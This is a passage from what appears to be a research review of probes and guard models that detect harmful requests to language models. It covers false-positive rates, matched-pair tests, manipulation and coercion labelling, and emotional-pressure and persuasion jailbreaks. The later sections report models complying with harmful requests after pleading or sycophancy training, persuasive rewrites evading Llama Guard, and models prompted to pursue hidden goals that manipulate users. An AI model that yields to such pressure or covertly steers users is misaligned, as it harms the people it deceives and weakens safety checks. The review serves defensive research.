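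Choosing a new threshold on some of the pairs helps, but even the best of these probes would still make far too many errors to block requests on its own. On the other pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was 16–30% for logistic regression and 23–33% for difference of means.

### The right order within a pair, but no usable threshold

The difference-of-means probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83–93% of the 70 pairs. This is well above their AUROC on the same requests, because AUROC also compares each harmful request with the harmless requests in all the other pairs.

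Suppose a probe gives these scores to two invented pairs:

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless partner |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 7 |
| Insurance fraud | 5 | 3 |

In both pairs, the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one. But the harmless malware request scores higher than the harmful fraud request, so the detector ranks only three of the four harmful–harmless comparisons correctly, and AUROC is 0.75. A threshold low enough to catch the fraud request also flags the harmless malware request. In real use, a detector receives each request without its partner, so ranking each pair correctly is of little use.

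A shuffling test supports the idea that a shared topic or wording moves both scores in a pair. Schwarz randomly swapped the harmless partners within each category, keeping all scores unchanged. For Llama, the share of pairs in the right order fell from 83% to an average of 71%. The true pairing also mattered for three other models, but the result for Qwen2.5-32B was borderline. The test does not identify what the paired requests share or prove that this caused the fall in AUROC.

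Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" for a probe that ranks the original data very well, shows a serious problem at its original threshold, loses more than 0.10 AUROC on the pairs, and still has an average error above 20% after the threshold is changed. Schwarz set these conditions in advance and required the confidence intervals to support each one. Three of the five probes met all the conditions. The two Qwen probes did not, because their intervals extended below the required limits.

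The probes were trained on only 200 requests, none of them chosen as a harmless request on a dangerous topic. The result is strong evidence against training probes this way, but much weaker evidence against probes such as Gemini's, whose training includes hard negatives. The pairs consist only of single requests in English, and two of the five models had had their refusal behaviour removed.

The pairs are synthetic, so the rates do not estimate how often real security or medical staff would encounter false alarms. No second person labelled the pairs, but Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol judge every request without access to the existing labels, and its judgements matched 94% of the labels. Removing the pairs with mismatches changed AUROC by at most 0.023 and false-positive rates by at most 3.6 percentage points.

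The automated judge rated the matching lower. It found a shared topic in 93% of its readings but a shared form in only 72%. A classifier trained on the pairs could use differences in form as an extra clue, which would cast more doubt on the good results of such training than on the failure of the AdvBench probes.

The samples are small, so the rates are imprecise. The lowest rate in the main test, 48 of 70 harmless requests flagged, has a 95% interval from 56% to 79%. That is precise enough to show a serious problem but not to rank models by size, and seven pairs per category are too few to compare topics.

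### Conflicting results on XSTest

Wang and colleagues' probes flagged far more of XSTest's harmless prompts than Schwarz's did. The two set-ups differ in almost every design choice.

| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Schwarz |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The last | One chosen for each model, such as the 11th of 32 or the 48th of 64 |
| Pooling | The last token | The highest value of each activation across tokens |
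| Classifier | Support vector machine | Difference of means |
| Threshold | The boundary learned in training | The fifth percentile of 100 AdvBench scores |
| Harmful training data | Several datasets | AdvBench |
| XSTest prompts flagged | 40–80% | 0–1.2% |

The type of classifier is unlikely to explain the gap by itself. On the activations Schwarz used, none of the three alternative classifiers, including a support vector machine, flagged any XSTest prompts on any of the five models.

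The threshold could explain much more. If ordinary instructions scored about 0, XSTest prompts about 6, and AdvBench requests between 8 and 12, a support vector machine trained to separate ordinary instructions from AdvBench requests would put its boundary near 4, about halfway between the two classes, and flag most of XSTest. A threshold at the fifth percentile of the AdvBench scores would be slightly above 8 and flag almost none of XSTest. AUROC for AdvBench against XSTest would be close to 1 in both cases.

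The training data could also matter, because AdvBench consists mostly of instructions and many XSTest prompts are questions. A probe trained on AdvBench can therefore give "How do I kill a Python process?" a low score because it is a question, even if the probe doesn't detect that "kill" is harmless here. Some of Wang and colleagues' probes were trained on ForbiddenQuestions and could have the opposite bias, giving harmless questions high scores.

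A classifier may not need to understand a sentence to flag few XSTest requests. Schwarz trained two text classifiers on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests. Neither uses a language model, so neither can use an understanding of the whole sentence to work out what a word means. The classifier based on word counts still flagged 4.8% of XSTest, and the one based on runs of characters flagged 0.8%. At the same thresholds, they flagged 66% and 80% of the harmless requests in the 70 pairs.

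The choices of layer and pooling method remain possible causes, because Schwarz used the same layer and pooling method for all four classifiers on each model, and Wang and colleagues compared layers on other datasets.

Another detector in Schwarz's study uses the model's activations while it writes its answer, and flags the request if they are more similar to stored harmful examples than to stored harmless ones. On three of the same five models, it flagged 63–70% of XSTest, close to the high rates above. But it flagged 46–74% of the harmless partners in the 70 pairs, fewer than the difference-of-means probe did on each of those models. A developer who compared the two detectors only on XSTest would have chosen the difference-of-means probe, even though it raised more false alarms on harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones.

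The two sets of XSTest results are compatible because they come from different detectors at different thresholds. The cause of the gap is still unknown. Researchers could separate the effect of the threshold from that of the activations by training both kinds of probe on the same data and testing each on XSTest with both threshold rules.

### Training on matched pairs

Schwarz also trained new probes on the pairs for three of the five models. The tests used five-fold cross-validation and kept both members of a pair in the same fold, so a probe never trained on the partner of a request it was tested on. With about 56 training pairs in each round, AUROC on the held-out pairs rose to 0.980–0.995.

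A simplified model shows why pairs help. Suppose the activations of a request are the sum of a part $t$ for its topic and form and a part $h$ that is added for a harmful action and subtracted for a harmless one. The usual training data take harmful requests from one range of topics and harmless requests from another, so the difference of means is

$$w = (\bar t_{\text{harmful}} - \bar t_{\text{harmless}}) + 2h$$

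The bracketed term, which is the difference between the two average topics, makes the probe respond to topic. A harmless question about malware then gets a high score because it resembles the harmful training examples in everything except the action. If the probe is trained on matched pairs, the two average topics are equal, so the bracketed term is zero and $w = 2h$. Training on matched pairs also discourages logistic regression from relying on topic, because a high score for the harmless request in a pair increases the loss.

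The table compares detectors on the 70 pairs. The error is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, measured on pairs that were not used to choose the threshold.

| Training data | Input to the classifier | AUROC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Activations, difference of means | 0.701–0.860 | 23–33% |
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Word counts | 0.535 | 50% |
| Matched pairs | Activations | 0.980–0.995 | 4–11% |
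| Matched pairs | Word counts | 0.955 | 12% |
| Matched pairs | Counts of character runs | 0.954 | 16% |
| Matched pairs | Sentence embeddings from MiniLM | 0.908 | 20% |

The high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that separates these pairs. It doesn't prove that the probe has learned what makes an action harmful, because a classifier that only counts words reaches 0.955 with the same training. The words alone must therefore still reveal much about whether an action is harmful.

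Some of those words may be legitimate evidence of whether a request is harmful. In the invented phishing pair, "rewrite" and "mark" name the actions that make one request harmful and the other harmless. A classifier that learned these verbs would do well on similar pairs, but a user could get past it by asking the model to "mark the phrases to change so that more customers click". Other clues may be accidents of how the pairs were made. One language model drafted the 70 main pairs, and it may have used certain phrasings more often for harmless work. One person decided what to accept, and those choices could also have left a pattern.

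The activation probes learned more than the peculiarities of the 70 pairs they were fitted to. Without further training, they scored an AUROC of 0.972–0.982 on the set of 120 pairs and 0.930–0.973 on the set of 217. But all the sets follow the same labelling rule and the same reviewer's judgement, and AUROC does not show how many harmless requests the probes would flag at a threshold carried over from the original set. Testing the word-count classifiers on the other sets in the same way would show whether the probes generalise better than classifiers based on vocabulary. Pairs written independently by security staff would be a stronger test of both methods.

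Schwarz also changed both the training data and the activations, so either or both may explain the improvement. The probes trained on pairs used activations from the last token of the request, inside the model's chat template, and from a different layer than the AdvBench probes.

Two further detectors suggest that matched pairs are not the only remedy. Schwarz fitted them to a separate collection of about 3,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. The simpler one adjusts the difference of means by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the activations vary within each class:

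$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

This gives less weight to directions in which requests vary a lot, and topic could be one of them. The method reached an AUROC of 0.945–0.974 on the 70 pairs without any training on pairs. The other detector estimates a new covariance for each request it judges, using the nearest training requests, and reached 0.943–0.964.

The detectors' thresholds also came from the separate collection, where each detector caught 95% of harmful requests and flagged one harmless request in 479. At those thresholds, the detectors caught 87–97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 13–26% of the harmless ones. On the three other sets, they flagged 5–14% of harmless requests but caught only 56–91% of harmful ones.

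These results are much better than those of the AdvBench probes, but they may somewhat overstate how well the method works, since Schwarz picked the two detectors for this test after seeing that they ranked the pairs well. Even so, the false-positive rate rose from 0.2% on the collection used to set the threshold to at least 5% on every set of pairs. A developer who checked only the 0.2% figure would badly underestimate the rate of false alarms among users who do legitimate work on dangerous topics.

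### Permission that does not appear in the text

Better training data can teach a detector to use the action a request describes. They cannot supply facts that the request leaves out. Schwarz expresses the difference by writing the correct label as a function of three things:

$$H = h(T, I, C)$$

$T$ is the text, $I$ is the user's intention, and $C$ is the context, including the user's role, the target and whether the user is authorised. A probe directly measures only the activations that the text produces.

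Suppose 1,000 people send the request about unpatched servers, word for word, and ten of them have no permission. If the model and its settings are the same, the request produces essentially the same activations, so all 1,000 people get the same score. A threshold below that score flags all ten intruders and all 990 authorised users, while a threshold above it flags nobody. Every comparison between an intruder and an authorised user is a tie, so AUROC is exactly 0.5, however good the probe and its training data are.

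What remains is a decision about costs. If a share $q$ of the senders lack permission, a missed attack costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, then flagging the request has the lower expected cost when

$$q\,C_m > (1-q)\,C_f$$

If one missed attack is as bad as 100 false alarms, the developer should flag the request when the share of its senders who lack permission is just under 1% or higher. The detector can't tell from the text which senders lack permission, and the developer may not know what share of them do.

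Users can say they have permission, but so can intruders. A detector that lowers its score for such claims is easy for attackers to evade, while one that ignores them continues to flag honest professionals. In Schwarz's pairs, authorisation affected the label only if the request stated it. The labelling rule was to mark a request "uncertain" if its action, target, authorisation or likely effect was unclear. The 450 pairs therefore measure how well probes use differences stated in the text. They don't provide a false-positive rate for requests whose legitimacy depends on something unstated.

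A system needs evidence from outside the request to separate those users. Schwarz suggests authenticated records of a user's role, authorisation and ownership of the target, along with rate limits and human review for cases the system cannot settle. For example, a security firm's verified account could carry permission to test a named set of servers. Under this proposal, a high probe score alone would not override such a record, and the other checks would still run when the score was low. Schwarz did not build or test such a system, so its effect on false positives and missed attacks is unknown.

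## Requests for help in manipulating or coercing other people

A request for help with a message to a partner, customer or debtor may leave out whether the message's claims are true and what the recipient has reason to fear. A harmful request may also contain no alarming words, so a detector trained on requests about bombs and malware could miss it. Measuring how often that happens requires a rule for deciding which of these requests are harmful.

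### Persuasion, manipulation, pressure and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. It treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and coercion as something separate. The table gives the study's distinctions, with invented messages from someone who wants a colleague to swap shifts.

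| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Giving facts and sound reasons, with an open goal, for the person to weigh | "Could you take Friday? My son is having surgery." |
| Manipulation | Deliberately bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason | "Everyone already thinks you're selfish. Don't prove them right." |
| Deception | Manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief | "The manager has put you down for Friday." (She hasn't.) |
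| Coercion | Restricting the person's choices by force | "Take Friday or I'll send your photos to the whole office." |

The study doesn't define pressure separately, but four of its eight "manipulative cues" describe forms of it: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The other four are false promises, maligning an out-group, making the person doubt their surroundings, and making them doubt their own perception. Pressure can be defined as anything that makes it emotionally or socially harder to refuse or delay, while leaving the person free to do so. It gradually becomes coercion as refusal stops being a realistic choice.

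Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish "process harm" from "outcome harm". Manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the new belief or action is against the person's interests. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is based on outcome harm, since it prohibits manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A classifier that screens requests has to decide before anyone has written or sent the message, so at best it has evidence about process harm.

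The two standards can disagree about the same message. A guilt trip that fails, for example, is harmful by the first standard but harmless by the second. In conversations between Gemini 3 Pro and study participants, appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less movement towards the model's position, while maligning a group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

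### Four hard cases

Suppose a user asks for a negotiation script with the line "I have another offer and need your answer by Friday." The line gives the other side relevant facts if the offer and deadline are real but is deceptive if the user invented them, and the request may read the same either way. The study's definition of false urgency covers pressing people to act by "emphasising a limited timeframe" and does not require the deadline to be false, so taken literally, it would count an honest deadline as manipulation.

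A debt-collection letter might warn that the lender will go to court unless the debtor pays within 30 days. This could fit the definition of coercion because it uses a threat to narrow the debtor's choices. But most people would accept the letter if the debt is real and the lender has the right to sue, so a labelling rule must also consider whether the sender is entitled to make the threat. A letter that falsely warns of arrest that evening is easier to classify because it relies on a false belief and on fear.

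A user might ask for a message that will get a partner to hand over their phone. "If you loved me, you'd have nothing to hide" appeals to guilt, while "You're not leaving until you unlock it" is coercion. "Please bring your phone tonight so we can talk about those messages" looks like a plain request, but a sender with a history of violence could mean it as a threat that only the recipient would recognise.

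In the fourth case, a shop uses a system prompt to instruct its sales chatbot to steer customers towards an extended warranty without revealing that goal. This is not rational persuasion, which requires an open goal, but it may not be manipulation either if everything the chatbot tells customers is true and relevant. The person at risk here is the customer, and a classifier that reads only the customer's messages never receives the instruction that creates the risk.

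### Why training on explicit harm could miss these requests

Wording is the most obvious reason a probe might miss such requests. "Write a text asking my girlfriend why she needs a passcode if she's being honest" contains no word typical of AdvBench. Its topic is closer to the everyday advice in Alpaca, so a probe that partly detects topic would tend to give it a low score. A probe that had learned something more general about harming people might still catch it.

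Harm that depends on the relationship between the people involved is harder to detect, because the request may not mention a history of violence. Some users do reveal an intent to coerce, for example by asking for a message that will make someone too frightened to refuse. A detector can learn from those requests, but only if someone has labelled them.

Reliable labels are hard to get. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to judge whether Gemini's replies contained each of the eight cues. The judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but 57.3% accurate on a second set with many edge cases and no obvious negatives. Experts then reviewed a small sample of the difficult replies. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with ordinary annotators.

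Some labelling schemes also do not clearly separate manipulation from persuasion. *DialogGuard* (2025) scores chatbot responses for "mental manipulation" from 0 to 2. Its middle score covers gaslighting and guilt-tripping, but also "persuasive techniques" and "emotional appeals", which could describe an honest charity letter.

Unreliable labels limit what any test can measure. If a tenth of the requests labelled harmless were in fact manipulative, a perfect detector would flag that tenth and have a measured false-positive rate of 10%. Nobody could use that test set to check whether a detector's true false-positive rate is below 1%.

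### Hazard categories in published guard models

A guard model's hazard categories indicate what its makers set out to label. The table lists the entries closest to manipulation or coercion in five published schemes, the last two of which come from datasets for training guard models.

| Scheme | Closest categories | Names manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Non-violent crimes, including personal and financial crimes | No |
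| WildGuard | Illegal activities; false or misleading information | No |
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical acts, including harassment, insults and threats | No |
| Aegis2.0 | Manipulation; fraud/deception; harassment | Yes |
| SafeAtlas-VL | Persuasion and manipulation; fraud or deceptive action; influence operations | Yes |

The Llama Guard categories listed in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) include non-violent crimes, which would probably cover blackmail. Guilt-tripping a partner is usually legal and has no obvious place in the list. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) reports that WildGuard's makers published only category names and counts, without definitions, so it is unclear where a manipulative message would fall. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't mention manipulation in its definition of unethical acts, but the definition ends with other behaviour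 that is legal but still considered unethical, which is broad enough to include it.

*Aegis2.0* (2025) has 12 core categories and nine finer ones. Annotators could also mark ambiguous examples "Needs Caution" instead of having to label them "unsafe", which would suit cases like the negotiation script. The two Nemotron guards were trained on this dataset or data derived from it, so their training data probably included labelled examples of manipulation. None of the five schemes seems to have a separate category for coercion, though threats and harassment cover part of it.

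A dataset may have a category for manipulation but few examples in it. In *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers images as well as text, 2,150 of the 228,727 image-level labels are "Persuasion and Manipulation", or 0.9% of all the labels and 2.9% of the harmful ones. The category also combines persuasion with manipulation, which the DeepMind definitions separate.

There is some indirect evidence that scarcity of training examples matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how often language models gave harmful replies after safety training. With a standard training method, they did so 29.7% of the time for kinds of harm that made up less than 5% of the training data, and 16.5% of the time for more common kinds. The study tested the models' replies, not detectors, and the rare kinds of harm may have been harder for other reasons.

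A guard with no manipulation category may still flag a manipulative request under another heading, and having the category doesn't guarantee that a guard will catch the request. The list of categories therefore isn't enough to tell how well a guard performs.

### Transfer from one kind of harm to another

Missing categories would matter less if detectors trained on some kinds of harm reliably caught others. Maruyama and Pace studied how Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, represents seven kinds of harm from BeaverTails: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Their results need independent confirmation, because they describe their LessWrong post as exploratory and it carries an automated rejection notice from the forum.

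For each category, researchers computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 15 from 1,000 harmful requests and harmless Alpaca instructions. They repeated this at 39 stages of the model's training and tested each direction on further requests from the same category. AUROC was about 0.9 or higher in every category, even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. When a language model rewrote the test requests in different vocabulary, AUROC at the early stages fell to roughly 0.6–0.8. It was high again by the end of training, so the final directions do not depend only on the wording of the training requests. This is mildly encouraging for manipulation requests, which lack the usual vocabulary of harmful requests, but the rewritten requests still described the same kinds of harm.

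The study doesn't establish which categories transfer to which, because Maruyama and Pace tested every direction on the same outside collections of general harmful requests. They never tested, for example, the violence direction on privacy requests alone. They also compared the directions with one another using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster. Hate speech and discrimination were further away, and privacy was the clearest outlier.

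Cosine similarity is related to transfer. Let $\mu_0$ be the average activations of the harmless requests, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ the averages for two kinds of harm, so that the two directions are $w_A = \mu_A - \mu_0$ and $w_B = \mu_B - \mu_0$. If a probe uses $w_A$ to score requests of kind $B$, their average score exceeds that of the harmless requests by

$$w_A^\top(\mu_B - \mu_0) = w_A^\top w_B = \lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert\cos\theta$$

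where $\theta$ is the angle between the directions. Suppose scores follow normal curves of equal width, and that each kind of harm lies three standard deviations from the harmless requests along its own direction.

| Cosine similarity | AUROC on the new kind of harm | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |

Even a moderately similar direction could therefore miss most requests of a new kind at a strict threshold. The values in this table are illustrative, and real similarities may overstate transfer. The Olmo study computed all seven directions by subtracting the same Alpaca average, so they may be alike partly because BeaverTails differs from Alpaca in style. The directions already clustered at the earliest stage of training, and Maruyama and Pace think this may reflect shared wording or structure in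 the data.

None of the seven categories is manipulation. Financial crime overlaps with scams, and non-violent crime may overlap with blackmail. The demand for a partner's phone is perhaps closest to privacy violation, the category least like the others. That is a reason to doubt transfer, but it doesn't settle the question, because a realistic test would use ordinary messages between partners as its harmless requests. The calculation above would then need the average activations for those messages in place of Alpaca's, and the published similarities don't measure that comparison.

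*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) gives somewhat more support for a shared signal. It trained separate probes for different kinds of harm and found that their directions lay largely in a low-dimensional space. It then combined the probes by taking their highest score. On Llama-3.1-8B, the combination was accurate on 100 HarmBench requests at the middle layers, and on 100 harmless school mathematics problems at nearly all layers. But a HarmBench request about weapons could get its high score from a probe trained on weapons, so this result is not evidence of transfer between kinds of harm. Mathematics problems are also far easier to recognise as harmless than a request for a debt-collection letter.

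A cleaner test would remove one kind of harm from training altogether. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, though it was used to study how models produce harmful answers. The researchers labelled each AdvBench request with every category that applied, kept requests that were in one category but not a second, and checked by hand that none from the second remained. They also removed any overlap from the test requests. The same filtering would stop a detector trained on "fraud" from learning about manipulation through romance scams.

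### Prompts that could serve as test material

The DeepMind study gave Gemini 3 Pro two kinds of system prompt, both of which set a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. The "explicit steering" prompts also instructed the model to use particular manipulative cues. The "non-explicit steering" prompts left out that instruction and prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant. Across nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either talked to the model or read static information cards.

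In the policy experiments, the language-model judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. In conversations with simulated participants, the rates were 64.5% under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 1.9% under a control prompt that told the model to help the person reach a decision.

A detector could be run on all three kinds of prompt, with the explicit prompt labelled harmful and the control harmless. The covert-goal prompt raises the same question as the sales assistant, so its label would depend on the developer's policy. The explicit prompt may be too easy to detect, since it asks for the manipulative cues outright. There may also be too few distinct prompts. The policy experiments argued for or against each of nine policies, so one template would give only 18 versions, far too few to check a 1% false-positive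 rate.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has a more varied set of 1,000 scenarios about emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, purchases and life plans. A prompt gives the model a "hidden KPI" (a performance target), describes the user's vulnerabilities, and tells the model never to mention the target. The model then talks to a simulated user for four turns, and a second model scores the conversation from 0 to 10 for 15 manipulation strategies. After standardisation, these scores correlated at 0.46 with human annotators' scores.

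For two models, they also tried a "negative pressure" prompt, with goals such as making the user more dependent, and a "benign guidance" prompt that told the model to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. Running both prompts on the same scenarios could produce nearly matched pairs. If both prompts keep the standard template, a detector that relies on the phrase "hidden KPI" would also flag the benign version, which would expose the shortcut.

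For DeepSeek-V3.2, negative pressure raised the average score for encouraging dependency by 0.70 and for emotional blackmail by 0.36, while benign guidance lowered them by 1.41 and 1.03. For GPT-5.4, neither prompt had much effect on how well the simulated user resisted. A model's behaviour is therefore a poor basis for labelling the prompt, since an instruction to manipulate is still an instruction to manipulate when the model doesn't carry it out effectively.

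Both studies measure how models behave, not whether a classifier flags the prompt. In both, the model is the manipulator and the person talking to it is the target. Akbulut and colleagues explicitly exclude the use of AI to write manipulative content for other purposes, which is closer to what the user with the partner's phone wants. They describe a more relevant 2025 benchmark, *PersuSafety*, which tests whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks, but it also measures models' refusals rather than a classifier's output. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) provides 401 expert-annotated pairs of instructions and responses, but the annotations concern manipulation in the responses, so a researcher would have to relabel the instructions.

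A search of machine-learning preprints found no study that trained a detector on explicit harm, tested it on requests for help with manipulation or coercion, and reported a false-positive rate. The search did not cover medical databases or research on coercive control, a pattern of domination in close relationships, so such a test may exist. The nearest results come from Fomin's probes, which missed many more openly harmful requests when trained without any, and from the Olmo directions. Neither included manipulation as a category or used honest negotiation scripts or lawful debt letters as harmless comparisons.

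## Pressure on the model and indirect wording

Users can also pressure the model, for example by pleading with it or saying that a refusal would hurt them. Some of these users want something harmful, but many who plead do not. An evaluation therefore needs separate error rates for harmful and harmless requests, each with and without pressure.

| Case | Invented example | Should a detector flag it? |
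|---|---|---|
| Pressure added to an openly harmful request | A request for malware, followed by a plea not to let the user down | Yes |
| A harmful request with reasons | The same request, presented as material for a security course | Yes, unless the reasons change what the user is asking for |
| An aim that is only implied | "What would make my ex think I know where she goes at night?" | Yes, though only the likely purpose makes it harmful |
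| Pressure with no harmful request | "I'm begging you, my thesis is due in an hour. Why won't this file open?" | No |

Published categories often combine the first two cases. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, groups logical argument, appeals to authority, social obligation and urgency under persuasion. A detector's recall on "persuasion" may therefore measure how often it catches emotional pressure, reasoned argument or both.

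### Praise, trust, dependency and disappointment

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested emotional pressure without changing the harmful request. They gave a model 296 clearly harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, each in two separate conversations, once alone and once followed by a passage of 31 to 39 words. They assigned each request one of four passages, based on praise, trust, dependency or disappointment. Each passage also urged the model to answer directly.

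The researchers tested three Qwen3.5 base models before and after training. The training data mixed 1,000 sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree with them too readily, with 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples.

| Model | Version | Refused without pressure | Refused with pressure | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Base | 41.9% | 65.2% | +23.3 |
| 2B | After sycophancy training | 41.9% | 57.4% | +15.5 |
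| 9B | Base | 87.2% | 90.9% | +3.7 |
| 9B | After sycophancy training | 78.4% | 65.5% | −12.8 |
| 35B | Base | 88.9% | 91.9% | +3.0 |
| 35B | After sycophancy training | 80.4% | 64.2% | −16.2 |

Pressure lowered refusal only in the two larger models, and only after the sycophancy training. All three base models refused more often under pressure, and the study does not establish why. Three of the four passages mention refusing, which may have made a refusal a more likely continuation. Some of the increase could also come from answers that were easier to classify, because repetitive and unclear answers counted as neither refusal nor compliance.

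The fall in refusals among the larger trained models reflects real reversals on individual requests. Wang, Zou and Wu compared the 35B model with a version that had learned less sycophancy from the same examples. They added an internal signal associated with sycophancy while training this version, so that its weights would learn less of the behaviour, and removed the signal before testing. Without pressure, both versions refused 235 of the requests. Under pressure, the ordinary version gave usable harmful help on at least 54 of these, and the less sycophantic version gave none on those 54.

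These figures measure what the model wrote, not whether a detector would have flagged the request. A model can comply with a request that a probe flags, or refuse one that a probe misses. Wang, Zou and Wu did not measure whether the models recognised the requests as harmful. A model may recognise the harm but answer to please the user, but they treat this as a hypothesis that needs its own test.

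### The same pressure can have opposite effects

Other forms of pressure also affect models differently. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a sales technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused and then asks for less. Most of the experiments used requests for a negative opinion about a kind of institution, not requests for dangerous help. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. The rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol.

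The technique gave no significant gain on requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks. However, Jordan cites a study of 126,000 conversations by Meincke and colleagues (2026) in which seven classic persuasion techniques raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3% on average.

Emotional wording may not be what makes a pressuring message effective. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models in conversations where a user kept pushing for a particular answer, none of which involved a harmful request. The models adopted the answer 15.0% of the time when the user simply repeated it and 13.2% when the user added emotional pressure. When the comparison was limited to the same items and models, emotional pressure lowered adoption by 3.2 percentage points. Most of the models that gave in had already done so after the first push.

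Insisting on an answer can also, by itself, change how often a model refuses. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models more often refused to judge whether texts were offensive when the prompt did not force them to answer. The four passages added to the SORRY-Bench requests combined an emotional appeal with an instruction to answer, so the effects of the appeal and the instruction cannot be separated. A passage containing only the instruction would have shown how much the appeal added.

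### Where the model represents harmfulness and refusal

Detection under pressure depends on whether the model still represents the request as harmful when it fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by harmfulness, while those at the end of the chat template grouped by whether the model refused. Removing the template tokens after the instruction lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench requests from 100% to 85% for Llama-2, from 96% to 59% for Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. The requests themselves did not change, so the models' refusals depended partly on the tokens that followed.

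They also tested the two directions on harmful requests by asking the model whether the prompt could cause harm. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from the activations tended to change the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. If refusal and harmfulness were the same signal, subtracting either direction would be expected to change the answer. On Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

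Their detector, Latent Guard, compares the activations at the last instruction token with the average for 100 harmful requests and the average for 100 harmless ones. With $h^l$ for the request's activations at layer $l$, and $\mu^l_+$ and $\mu^l_-$ for the harmful and harmless averages, the score over $L$ layers is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l,\mu^l_+)-\cos(h^l,\mu^l_-)\right]$$

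The detector flags a request if $\Delta$ is positive. A refusal score uses the same calculation at the end of the template, with averages for refused and accepted requests.

Jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes or elaborate role-play generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but sometimes left the harmfulness score high. Persuasive rewriting sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero. In those cases, the detector would classify the request as harmless for the same reason the model might fail to refuse it.

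Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on harmful requests that the model had failed to refuse, where a separate detector matters most. The ranges below cover Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.

| Harmful requests the model accepted | Caught by Latent Guard | Caught by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| With an adversarial suffix | 91–100% | 98–100% |
| In a jailbreak template, such as a role-play | 54–100% | 50–91% |
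| Rewritten with persuasive arguments | 42–75% | 0–18% |
| Without a jailbreak | 55–94% | 37–59% |

Latent Guard caught far more of the persuasive rewrites than Llama Guard 3, but still missed 25–58% of them. It flagged 0–22% of the harmless XSTest prompts that the models had refused, compared with 16–50% for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard used a cut-off of zero, while Llama Guard 3 output safe-or-unsafe labels, so the results do not show which detector would catch more at the same false-positive rate.

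Latent Guard did much worse on text from other sources. On ToxicChat, the Qwen2 version caught 34% of harmful prompts and flagged 20% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 47% and flagged 7%. The Llama-2 version caught 73% but flagged 65% of harmless prompts. The Qwen2 and Llama-3 versions caught 34% and 37% of the harassment examples in an OpenAI moderation dataset. Adding a small number of harmful examples from the relevant category raised these figures above 90%, but the test covered only harmful text, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

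### Would a harmfulness probe still work under pressure?

Pressure can make a model comply with a harmful request. The case for using a harmfulness probe is that the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, so a probe that reads the harmfulness signal should still flag the request when the model complies.

Some evidence supports the last step. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. Refusal also fell after the sycophancy training, but Zhao and colleagues used different training data and added no emotional pressure in their test.

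A probe may also keep working after larger changes to the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on base models from four families and ran them on later versions, one trained to reason and one trained for chat. AUROC stayed similar, although the direction associated with safety had turned by up to 35 degrees. However, thresholds did not transfer from one dataset to another.

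#### A plea after the request

Because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, a plea at the end of a message can't change the activations of the harmful request in front of it. If a probe takes the maximum token score over the user's message, then

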